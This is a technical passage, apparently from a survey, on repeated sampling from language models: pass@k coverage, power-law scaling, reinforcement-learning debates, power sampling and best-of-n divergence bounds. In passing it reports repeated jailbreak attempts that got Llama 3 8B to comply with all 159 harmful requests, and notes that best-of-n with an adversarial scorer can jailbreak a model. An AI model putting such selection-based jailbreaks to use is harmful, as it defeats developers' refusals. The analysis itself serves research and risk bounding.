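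The draws are still independent, but p has changed. The chance that a thousand draws include a particular unpopular idea has fallen from 63% to about 10%. Better execution could make up for this. Suppose the original model carries out an idea correctly 10% of the time and the post-trained model does so 90% of the time. The chance that one draw gives a correct version of the unpopular idea is then about 1 in 10,000 before post-training and 1 in 11,000 after. For a popular idea, post-training makes a correct version much more likely.

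Duplicates became a practical concern when researchers began to generate ideas in bulk. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found that experts judged a model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers, but also named the lack of diversity among the generated ideas as an open problem. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions in the role of a described person, all 50 calls gave the same answer for 57% of the combinations of person and question. In those cases, choosing among the 50 answers would have given the same result as taking the first one.

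Varying the prompt can diversify answers more than raising the temperature. Jang and colleagues reordered the options, rephrased the question and moved the description of the person to make 36 versions of each prompt. This added 0.42 nats of entropy to the answers, compared with 0.07 from a temperature of 1.5 and 0.003 from changes to spacing and punctuation. For metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled.

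Another remedy is to have the model generate each candidate with the earlier ones in its context, as it does when asked for a list. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, trained a model to do this at each step of a problem. On a puzzle where four given numbers must be combined to make 24, the model solved every case, while a search that sampled its steps independently solved 32% even with 100 attempts. Some of that difference comes from the training, because the new model had learned from complete searches, including their dead ends, while the other had seen only correct solutions.

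## Testing a model's reach with thousands of draws

To find out which problems a model can solve given enough attempts, researchers draw hundreds or thousands of answers to each problem and check them all. The usual measure is *coverage*, or pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k draws is correct. Coverage doesn't require picking out the correct draw, so it is an upper limit on the success rate of any system that has to choose one of them.

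### Estimating coverage and reading the curve

Taking k draws and noting whether any is correct gives only a yes or a no for each problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a steadier method from earlier work on code generation. They took a larger number of draws, N, and counted the correct ones, c. They then calculated the chance that k draws picked at random from the N would include a correct one:

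pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

"N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k draws from N, so the fraction is the chance of picking only wrong answers. If two of ten draws are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five draws contain only wrong answers, and pass@5 is 78%. A benchmark's coverage is the average pass@k over its problems.

Estimating p as c/N and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. If p is 10% and N and k are both ten, the true pass@10 is 65%, but this estimate averages 49%. The curve flattens as p rises, so an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The counting formula is unbiased for any k up to N.

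The pass@k estimate can still be imprecise. If a problem has one correct answer in 10,000 draws, its estimated pass@k is k/10,000, so at k = 10,000 a single correct draw makes it count as fully solved. The high end of a coverage curve therefore depends on the rarest successes, where chance and checking errors matter most.

Researchers usually plot coverage against k, with k on a logarithmic scale. At k = 1, coverage equals the average per-draw probability. A problem with per-draw probability p adds almost nothing to coverage when k is far below 1/p and almost its full weight when k is far above 1/p, so coverage at k is roughly the share of problems with p above 1/k. If the curve is a straight, rising line, each tenfold range of p contains about the same number of problems.

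### The scaling claim

Brown and colleagues tested models on five sets of problems. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics questions with short final answers, and MiniF2F-MATH requires formal proofs that a program can check. CodeContests has competitive programming problems. SWE-bench Lite has real issues from software projects, and each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code. They took 10,000 draws per problem, but only 250 on SWE-bench Lite because of the cost.

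| Benchmark and model | Fewer draws | More draws |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| MATH, Pythia-160M | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |
| CodeContests, all eight Pythia models | 0% with 1 | 0% with 10,000 |

At the time, the best system solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue. Repeated draws from a weaker model could also be cheaper than a single draw from a better one. With the same supporting software, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 with five attempts per issue, while GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 with one.

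Brown and colleagues found that many of the curves roughly follow a power law in the logarithm of coverage:

−ln(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. In the Llama row of the table, the left side falls from 0.188 to 0.016 as k grows a hundredfold, which implies a b of about 0.54. The fit is looser than for the better-known laws relating a model's performance to its training budget. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's curve on the formal proofs clearly departs from the fitted form, and the Pythia models have no curve to fit on CodeContests. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia's training data contained too little code.

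Models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. Weaker models needed more draws to reach a given level of coverage, but going from that level to a higher one took about the same multiple of draws for each model in the family.

### Why the average follows a power law

The power law is surprising because, if each draw solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k independent draws all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and found that failures on each problem do fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average across problems, because p varies widely between them.

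The simplest case is a benchmark whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failure after k draws is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

Coverage is k/(k + 1), and its negative logarithm is close to 1/k for large k, a power law with b = 1. The next table compares the share of problems still unsolved with the share on a benchmark where every problem has p = 0.5.

| Draws per problem | Every p is 0.5 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
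|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10^−301 | 0.1% |

With a single draw, the two benchmarks are indistinguishable. After 1,000 draws on the second, about 99% of expected failures come from the 0.5% of problems with p below 0.005.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let p be the chance that a single draw solves a problem. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate after k draws falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law only if the density has this form. A smaller b means more very hard problems and a slower fall. With b at 0.3, each tenfold increase in draws only halves the unsolved share.

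The theory also explains a case where the power law failed. In data on repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests, the attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded on every request within the allotted number of attempts. There were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average, so the success rate rose faster than a power law.

Extrapolating a coverage curve therefore means guessing at values of p too small for the test to measure. Suppose 10% of problems are unsolved after 10,000 draws and b is 0.3. If the power law continues, coverage will reach 97.5% at a million draws. But if the unsolved problems all have a p of 10^−12, coverage will stay at 90%. The first 10,000 draws could look much the same in both cases.

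Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a distribution to the observed success rates, with all problems that had no successes grouped in the lowest bin, and using the fit to calculate coverage at larger k. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error in b about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve. Those data were built to have a power-law tail, so the test shows how well the method measures such a tail but not whether a real benchmark has one.

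A finite benchmark eventually runs out of unsolved problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 126 of the 128 MATH problems within 10,000 draws. Extrapolating its power law to a million draws would leave about a sixth of a problem unsolved. The actual result would depend on p, the probability of success on a single draw, for each of the two remaining problems.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

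Tests with large k have become central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This training draws several answers to each problem and makes those that pass the check more likely. The dispute is over whether the trained model's solutions were already in the tail of the starting model, meaning the model before this training.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one draw, but the starting models overtook them as the number of draws, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment,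 training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's did not close the gap.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what the trained model can reason out. As further evidence, they report that the trained model's answers have low perplexity under the starting model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a low value means the text is unsurprising on average. They measured it on only two problems, and an average can hide a few decisive steps. In the 500-token proof described earlier, the three 1-in-1,000 decisions add about 21 nats of surprise. This raises the proof's perplexity by only 4% but makes the proof a billion times less likely.

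Wu and colleagues checked which questions each model solved, because gains on some questions and losses on others can cancel out in an overall score. In their largest comparison, they compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning, with its starting model, using up to 16,384 draws per question.

| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
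| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Some of these differences are luck, since a question with p near one over the number of draws may be solved or missed by chance. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here there are 3.6 times as many losses. The imbalance can grow during training. In a separate run on olympiad problems with 256 draws each, gains fell from 13 questions after 30 steps to 5 after 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61.

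An earlier ProRL version was an exception, keeping its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of draws tested. Training by imitation was also better than reinforcement learning at widening coverage. Wu and colleagues trained another model on the same dataset by each method. Fine-tuning on worked answers maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had higher coverage than its starting model at every number of draws tested.

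Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 draws, but the solutions were never rare. The researchers had chosen problems the model failed under greedy decoding, and its average chance of success per random draw was already 23.5%. With eight draws each, it solved 78% of them. The result shows how misleading greedy decoding can be, but it is not strong support for Yue and colleagues because it does not test whether reinforcement learning can reach solutions with a tiny p.

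Du and colleagues also found that a short period of training mostly changed the format of answers. In another small model, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%, and the share that were both correct and in that format rose from 5% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. A test that accepted only the required format would therefore have counted many solutions the model could already produce as new. Another 2,000 training steps did improve the answers themselves, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30% to 41%.

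### A family of problems with no successes at first

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present the clearest case against a fixed bound in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build machines to sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles with 128 draws each, but after training it solved all of the test puzzles.

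*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on this family. A common algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of draws. If every answer fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that group. With a p of 10^−5 and 16 draws in a group, only about one group in 6,250 would contain a success.

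Sun and colleagues got around this by first giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. Partial credit soon stopped helping, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. When they then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps before rising abruptly to nearly 100%. Training could build on partly correct programs, so it did not need to start from a rare complete solution.

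Cai and colleagues also raised coverage, but they used a teacher model to do it. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 draws, fine-tuned the model on about 20 of the teacher's worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. The three rounds raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied the solutions, this result does not show that reinforcement learning alone could have found them.

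### What no successes in 128 draws can establish

If a puzzle's p is 0.001, the chance of seeing no success in 128 draws is 88%. If its p is 10^−12, the chance is almost 100%. Seeing no success in 128 draws is therefore only weak evidence for the smaller value.

Pooling the puzzles gives a tighter limit. Assuming the Manufactoria result covers all 100 test puzzles, it amounts to 12,800 failed draws. The chances of that many draws all failing are as follows.

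| True p on every puzzle | No success on one puzzle | No success on 100 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88% | 3 in a million |
| 10^−5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10^−12 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

By the rule of three, the average p before training was probably below about 1 in 4,300. It could still have been 10^−5, in which case about 69,000 draws would have given an even chance of solving a given puzzle. Sun and colleagues' evidence therefore does not show that the starting model was incapable of writing a correct program, but it does show that training raised the chance of success at least several thousandfold, and perhaps far more. Within a hundred draws, getting a correct program went from very unlikely to almost certain.

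The same limit applies to Yue and colleagues' results. Their successes with the starting model are good evidence that many solutions were within practical reach before training. But this evidence doesn't extend to problems the starting model never solved, and claiming that those solutions must have been somewhere in its tail would repeat the exact-support argument. Similarly, the trained model might still solve a question "lost" in Wu and colleagues' comparison once in 100,000 draws. Yue and colleagues also sampled with top-p at 0.95, so the starting model's failures in their tests put no limit on its success probability p without truncation.

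Importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used for single tokens, could in principle measure much smaller values of p. Researchers would draw solutions from the trained model, divide the starting model's probability of each correct solution by the trained model's, count incorrect solutions as zero, and average the results. With enough draws, this average approaches the starting model's p, provided the trained model can produce every correct solution that the starting model can. For long answers, though, the ratios could vary so widely that a few draws would dominate the average.

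### Lucky answers

On benchmarks that check only the final answer, some of the successes at large k are guesses. A random guess on an AIME question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so random guessing would solve about 23% of them within 256 draws and 64% within 1,024. Models don't guess evenly, but a model whose answers vary more has more chances to hit the right one by accident.

Lucky guesses could favour the starting model when many answers are drawn, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's final answers less varied. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues' starting model solved 93.3% of the questions within 8,192 draws, while an earlier ProRL version solved 83.3%. The difference is three of the 30 questions, and lucky guesses could account for some of it.

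Brown and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning in 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to GSM8K problems, and judged it sound in more than 90% of them. They also found one GSM8K problem whose answer key was wrong. The 8B model sometimes gave the wrong answer in the key and got credit for it, while the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave it in 10,000 draws and so appeared to have failed.

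Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, those with success rates below 5%. The starting model gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the starting model did so on five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model on four of six.

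These checks are reassuring for success rates of a few per cent, but less so for much rarer successes. If a model guesses the right number once in 1,000 draws and reasons its way there once in a million, about 999 of every 1,000 answers marked correct are guesses. Pythia-160M is right only 0.27% of the time on a single draw from MATH, so guesses may account for much of the 57% it reaches over many draws. But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also saw starting models overtake trained ones on programming, where it is much harder to guess an answer that passes a full set of tests.

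### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a different way of sampling from the starting model should give similar gains without training. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using *power sampling*, which aims to draw each complete text in proportion to its probability raised to a power α greater than 1.

Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model opens with method A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It opens with method B 60% of the time, followed by one of three endings, each with an overall probability of 20%. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it chooses A 57% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the opening choice instead, which gives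 A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so A's share falls to 31%. Power sampling favours an opening that leads to one very probable text over an opening that leads to many less probable ones.

Nobody can calculate the powered probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting. The software generates a block of text, picks a random position, and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' powered probabilities and the chance of proposing each. After enough rewrites, the accepted texts follow the intended distribution, but long texts may need impractically many rewrites.

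Karan and Du report that power sampling, which uses only the starting model's own probabilities and no scorer, nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH problems when each gave a single answer. It could beat reinforcement learning on programming and general instructions, which the reinforcement-trained model had not been trained on. With several draws per problem, power sampling had higher coverage than that model.

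It favours the likeliest texts, even though ordinary sampling may almost never produce them word for word. In the toy model with 500 choices between a usual and an unusual word, the most probable text is the most ordinary one, with the usual word every time, and its probability is about 10^−23. Setting α to 4 raises this to 93%.

Power sampling makes a solution rarer if its text is much less probable than the alternatives. If a correct proof is 1,000 times less likely than a familiar wrong one, setting α to 4 makes it 10^12 times less likely. Power sampling's success on standard benchmarks therefore supports the view that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on those benchmarks comes from favouring text that was already likely. It probably would not help with the Manufactoria puzzles unless the correct programs were already among the starting model's more probable texts.

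## How far best-of-n selection moves outputs from the base distribution

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the model's draws is correct, but a user usually wants a single answer. Best-of-n returns the draw that the scorer ranks highest, which changes the probabilities of the outputs the user sees. The scorer determines which outputs become more or less likely, and the number of draws limits how much their probabilities can change.

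### The winning draw's place in the ranking

An output's *quantile*, u, is the share of the base distribution that scores below it, so an output at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of draws. We assume for now that no two outputs have the same score and that each has a tiny probability. The quantile of one random draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout that range.

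The best of n draws has a quantile below t only if all n draws do, which has a probability of t^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

n·u^(n−1)

Since the original density is 1, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by n × u^(n−1). With ten draws, outputs at the very top of the ranking become ten times likelier, while median outputs are multiplied by 10 × 0.5^9, or about 0.02, which makes them about 51 times rarer.

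The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average logarithm of this factor, weighted by the new distribution:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

The last integral is the average of ln u for the winning draw, and it equals −1/n. The result is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence in nats | In bits | Average quantile of the winner |
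|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 18.5 | 0.999999 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 28.5 | 0.999999999 |

At large n, each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence from the base distribution. The divergence is the same whether the selector ranks outputs by wit, brevity or malice, because the derivation uses only their order. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* therefore treats the divergence as a measure of how much optimization a procedure has done.

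The winner's average quantile, n/(n + 1), is also the *win rate*, the chance that the winner outscores one fresh draw from the base distribution. This is because all n + 1 draws are equally likely to score highest, and the winner was chosen from n of them. A high win rate can still mean a small improvement. If a model's answers are all nearly equal in quality, the best of 1,000 will beat a fresh draw 99.9% of the time without being noticeably better.

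### When outputs repeat

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* derives the divergence formula for continuous scores, where two draws never tie. Real outputs are discrete, so the same text can come up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound for discrete outputs, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact.

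They start from the exact distribution. Let F(y) be the chance that one draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner is y if all n draws score no higher than y but do not all score lower, so its probability is

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

In their simplest example, a model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. The winner is 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 2^−n. With two draws, the divergence is 0.13 nats and the formula gives 0.19. With ten draws, it is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.40. With 1,000 draws, it is still 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9. The true value can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the divergence when an output with probability one half becomes certain.

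The formula is an upper bound in general, which can be shown by giving each output an interval of quantiles as wide as its probability and placing each draw at a random point in its output's interval. The formula is exact for these points. Each output corresponds to a whole interval of points, and merging points into groups can never increase a KL divergence.

Another example from Beirami and colleagues has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The exact distribution gives the following values.

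| Draws | Formula | True divergence | Chance of returning the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.41 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.82 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.67 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 9.21 | >99.9% |

The divergence stays near ln 4 (1.39 nats) while selection almost always returns the second-best output. It climbs once there are enough draws to find the best one, then levels off at ln 10,000 (9.21 nats).

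If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore almost exact when n²δ is much less than 1, which means that the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. The toy model of 500 word choices easily meets this condition, because its most probable text has a probability of about 10^−23 and n²δ is about 10^−5 even with a billion draws. GPT-4o's answers to the request for a random number fail this condition at any n, because 78% of them were 42. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula already gave too high a value at about 20 draws.

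They also propose an estimate of the divergence that uses the base probability of the winning output. The estimate tracked the true value closely in their examples. They conjecture that on average it never falls below the true value. Tens of thousands of numerical trials support this conjecture, but it has not been proved.

### No output becomes more than n times likelier

Best-of-n selection can make an output, or a class of outputs, at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The selected output can belong to a class only if at least one of the n draws does. If each draw has probability p of belonging to the class, the expected number of such draws is np, so the probability of getting at least one is at most np.

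This argument doesn't depend on the scorer, so the cap holds even if the scorer is biased, inaccurate or adversarial. The cap requires only that the n draws come independently from the base distribution and that the selector returns one of them unaltered. A selector that acts repeatedly on unfinished text can exceed the cap.

Best-of-n selection multiplies an output's probability by at most n, so tests run without selection can also limit the estimated risk with selection. If an unwanted output never appears in a million draws from one prompt, the rule of three puts its probability per draw below about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. If the same model then answers that prompt by best-of-100, the chance that the user sees the unwanted output is below about 3 in 10,000, whatever the scorer prefers.

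The higher the scorer ranks a class, the closer the class comes to the cap. If the scorer ranks the class above everything else, it wins whenever at least one draw belongs to it. If scores are unrelated to membership in the class, its probability stays at p. If the scorer ranks the class below everything else, it wins only when every draw belongs to it. The table applies these rules to a class with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 and adds a case in which 1% of the base distribution ranks above the class and the rest below it.

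| Rank of the class | Probability after selection | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 − (1 − p)^n | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Just below the top 1% | 0.99^n − (0.99 − p)^n | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.003% |
| Ignored by the scorer | p | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Last | p^n | 10^−30 | 10^−300 | 10^−3,000 |

As n grows, the probability of selecting an output from the class just below the top 1% rises, peaks at around 95 draws, and then falls. With 1,000 draws, this class is about 36 times rarer than in the base distribution, because at least one draw almost always scores higher. Drawing more samples can therefore make the unusual output a user wants less likely to be selected, unless the scorer ranks that kind of output at the very top.

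Selection can also suppress a class much faster than it can surface one. Two draws at most double the probability of a class, but they can cut the probability of a class the scorer ranks last from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Common outputs take more draws to remove. If a stock answer has a probability of 90% and the scorer ranks it last, best-of-n still returns it 35% of the time with ten draws, but only 0.003% of the time with 100. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n can make a model safer, but that with an adversarial scorer it can also jailbreak one, getting it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

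### Why a small divergence can hide a large change

Selecting the best of 1,000 draws raises the probability of the scorer's top-ranked class of outputs from 0.1% to 63%, but the KL divergence from the base distribution is at most 5.9 nats. An ordinary 500-token answer has a surprisal of 500 nats, so the divergence averages at most about 0.012 nats per token. If the scorer only separates the class from everything else, as a proof checker does, the divergence is only 3.7 nats, because outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities.

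Beirami and colleagues suggest that a limit on divergence could help compliance teams keep a deployed model close to a safe one. Whether such a limit keeps rare outputs rare depends on how rare they were. Raising a class from probability p to probability q requires a divergence of at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base distribution allows a class of outputs with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 to reach about 90%, and a one-in-a-million class to reach about 48%. KL divergence is an average over outputs, so the whole 5.9 nats can come from making one class more likely, while all other outputs keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

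Best-of-1,000 selection can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million class of outputs to at most 0.1%, because selecting from n draws multiplies the probability of any class by at most n. Knowing only that a system's divergence from the base distribution is below 5.9 nats gives a much weaker guarantee about rare outputs. A developer who replaces selection with training that limits only the divergence therefore loses the stronger guarantee. Limiting divergence does not guarantee quality either. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that a policy can score arbitrarily well under a KL penalty without being any more useful if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not negligibly rare.

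### The cost of near certainty

When q is 1, the expression above reduces to ln(1/p), the minimum divergence needed to guarantee an output from the class, as given earlier. This is 6.9 nats for a 1-in-1,000 class and 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion class.

Drawing outputs one at a time and stopping at the first that passes a threshold meets this minimum exactly. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure "rewind-and-repeat" and show that if a share w of draws pass, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the average number of draws is 1/w.

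For a class of outputs with a probability of 1 in 1,000, best-of-n needs 4,603 draws for a 99% chance of producing a member of that class. Rewind-and-repeat raises that chance to 100% with 1,000 draws on average, although about 1% of runs take more than 4,600. It uses fewer draws on average because it stops at the first success, but its scorer must identify whether an output is a success, whereas best-of-n only needs a scorer that can compare outputs. Beirami and colleagues find that rewind-and-repeat gains more reward for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for a given divergence.

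The number of draws in a single run also gives an estimate of the divergence of rewind-and-repeat. If the software accepts draw number M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1). This is zero if it accepts the first draw and about 7.5 nats if it accepts the thousandth. The estimate averages ln(1/w) over many runs, and computing it doesn't require knowing w.

Divergence from the base distribution can also give a lower bound on p, the probability that the base distribution gives a target class. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves, in different terms, that if a distribution produces only members of the class and its divergence from the base distribution is D, then p is at least e^−D.

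This bears on whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions. Suppose a trained model always solves a certain problem, and its complete answers diverge from the starting model's by 10 nats. The starting model must then solve the problem at least once in about 22,000 draws on average, so the solution was within practical reach before training, even if nobody had ever seen the model produce it. A divergence of 100 nats would guarantee a success probability of only 4 × 10^−44 per draw, which is too low to be useful. The solution may still have been within reach, however, because a change of wording or format can account for most of a divergence.

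### How many draws it takes to imitate another distribution

Another use of selection is to imitate a whole distribution, usually called a *policy*, such as that of a model with further training. Choosing among n draws multiplies no output's probability by more than n, so the resulting distribution's divergence from the base distribution cannot exceed ln n. Exactly imitating a policy whose divergence from the base distribution is D therefore takes at least e^D draws.

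Importance sampling weights each draw by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about e^D draws are also enough for this method if the logarithms of these ratios, for outputs typical of the target, cluster around their average, D.

The weights should average 1, but with far fewer than e^D draws they usually average much less, because the draws miss the outputs that hold most of the target's probability. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives lower bounds of the same exponential form on the number of draws needed.

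Chatterjee and Diaconis's result about estimates also applies to a selector that picks one of n draws at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that this selector returns a member of a class equals the average value of their estimate of the class's probability, so the selector imitates the target distribution well when the estimate is accurate.

In the toy model, each of 500 words is unusual with a probability of 10%. Suppose the goal is to imitate a writer who uses unusual words 20% of the time. The divergence per word is

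0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044 nats.

Over 500 words, this comes to 22.2 nats, or about 4.4 billion draws (e^22.2). This estimate has a wide margin because the log-ratio varies from one text to another with a standard deviation of about 7 nats, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 1,400 in the number of draws. A crude imitation might take a few million draws and a faithful one a few trillion.

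The e^D rule can fail entirely if the ratios do not cluster. Suppose a policy copies the base distribution half the time and otherwise writes one particular text, whose base probability is e^−40. Its divergence is about 19.3 nats, which under the rule implies 240 million draws. Sampling that text even once from the base distribution would take around 10^17 draws. The average of 19.3 describes neither half of the policy's outputs, because the log ratio is near zero for one half and about 40 nats for the other.

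Beh and colleagues replace the average with an exact condition. As a problem grows harder, the estimates stay accurate if and only if the probability ratio for an output drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with n. In the example, half of the target's outputs have a ratio of about 10^17, so n must be far larger than that. For plain sampling from the base distribution, the average number of occurrences, np, must grow without limit. Measuring a probability precisely therefore takes many occurrences, whereas practical reach needs an average of only 0.7.

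### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can include a penalty of β for each nat of divergence from the original model. Ideally, this training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt.

Best-of-n and the tilt both shift probability towards high-scoring outputs, but best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, while the tilt also uses their size. Suppose a one-in-a-million output has a reward 20β higher than all the others, which have equal rewards. The tilt multiplies its weight by e^20, or about 485 million, which raises its probability to 99.8%. Best-of-1,000 raises it to 0.1%, and would do so however small the difference in reward.

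*BoNBoN Alignment* derives the policy with the highest win rate against the base model for a given divergence from it. This policy multiplies each output's base probability by e^(cu), where u is the output's score quantile under the base model and c is a constant. The win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of this optimum at every n. The gap is largest at two draws, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. The proof assumes continuous scores. The same scorer selects the outputs and decides the comparisons, so the result does not show that the outputs are better by any other standard.

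The paper also reports training a model to imitate best-of-n, so that one draw has the same effect as drawing n times and selecting the best. The new model has its own base distribution, and the cap on further selection applies relative to that distribution. If the imitation is perfect, taking the best of m draws from the new model is equivalent to taking the best of mn draws from the old one.

*Soft best-of-n* combines selection with reward sizes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as taking n draws and picking one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ). As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes random and the output returns to the base distribution. For a fixed λ, more draws bring the result closer to the exponential tilt with β = λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted distribution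 from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ))/n.

With 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.013 nats at λ = 0.25, so the match is close. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 5.5 nats, which guarantees very little. A gentle tilt therefore takes few draws to imitate, but a strong tilt that favours a single top output takes more than 1/p draws, where p is that output's probability. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that soft best-of-n approaches the ideal result of reinforcement learning from human feedback as the number of draws goes to infinity, provided that rewards are bounded and the learned reward is accurate.

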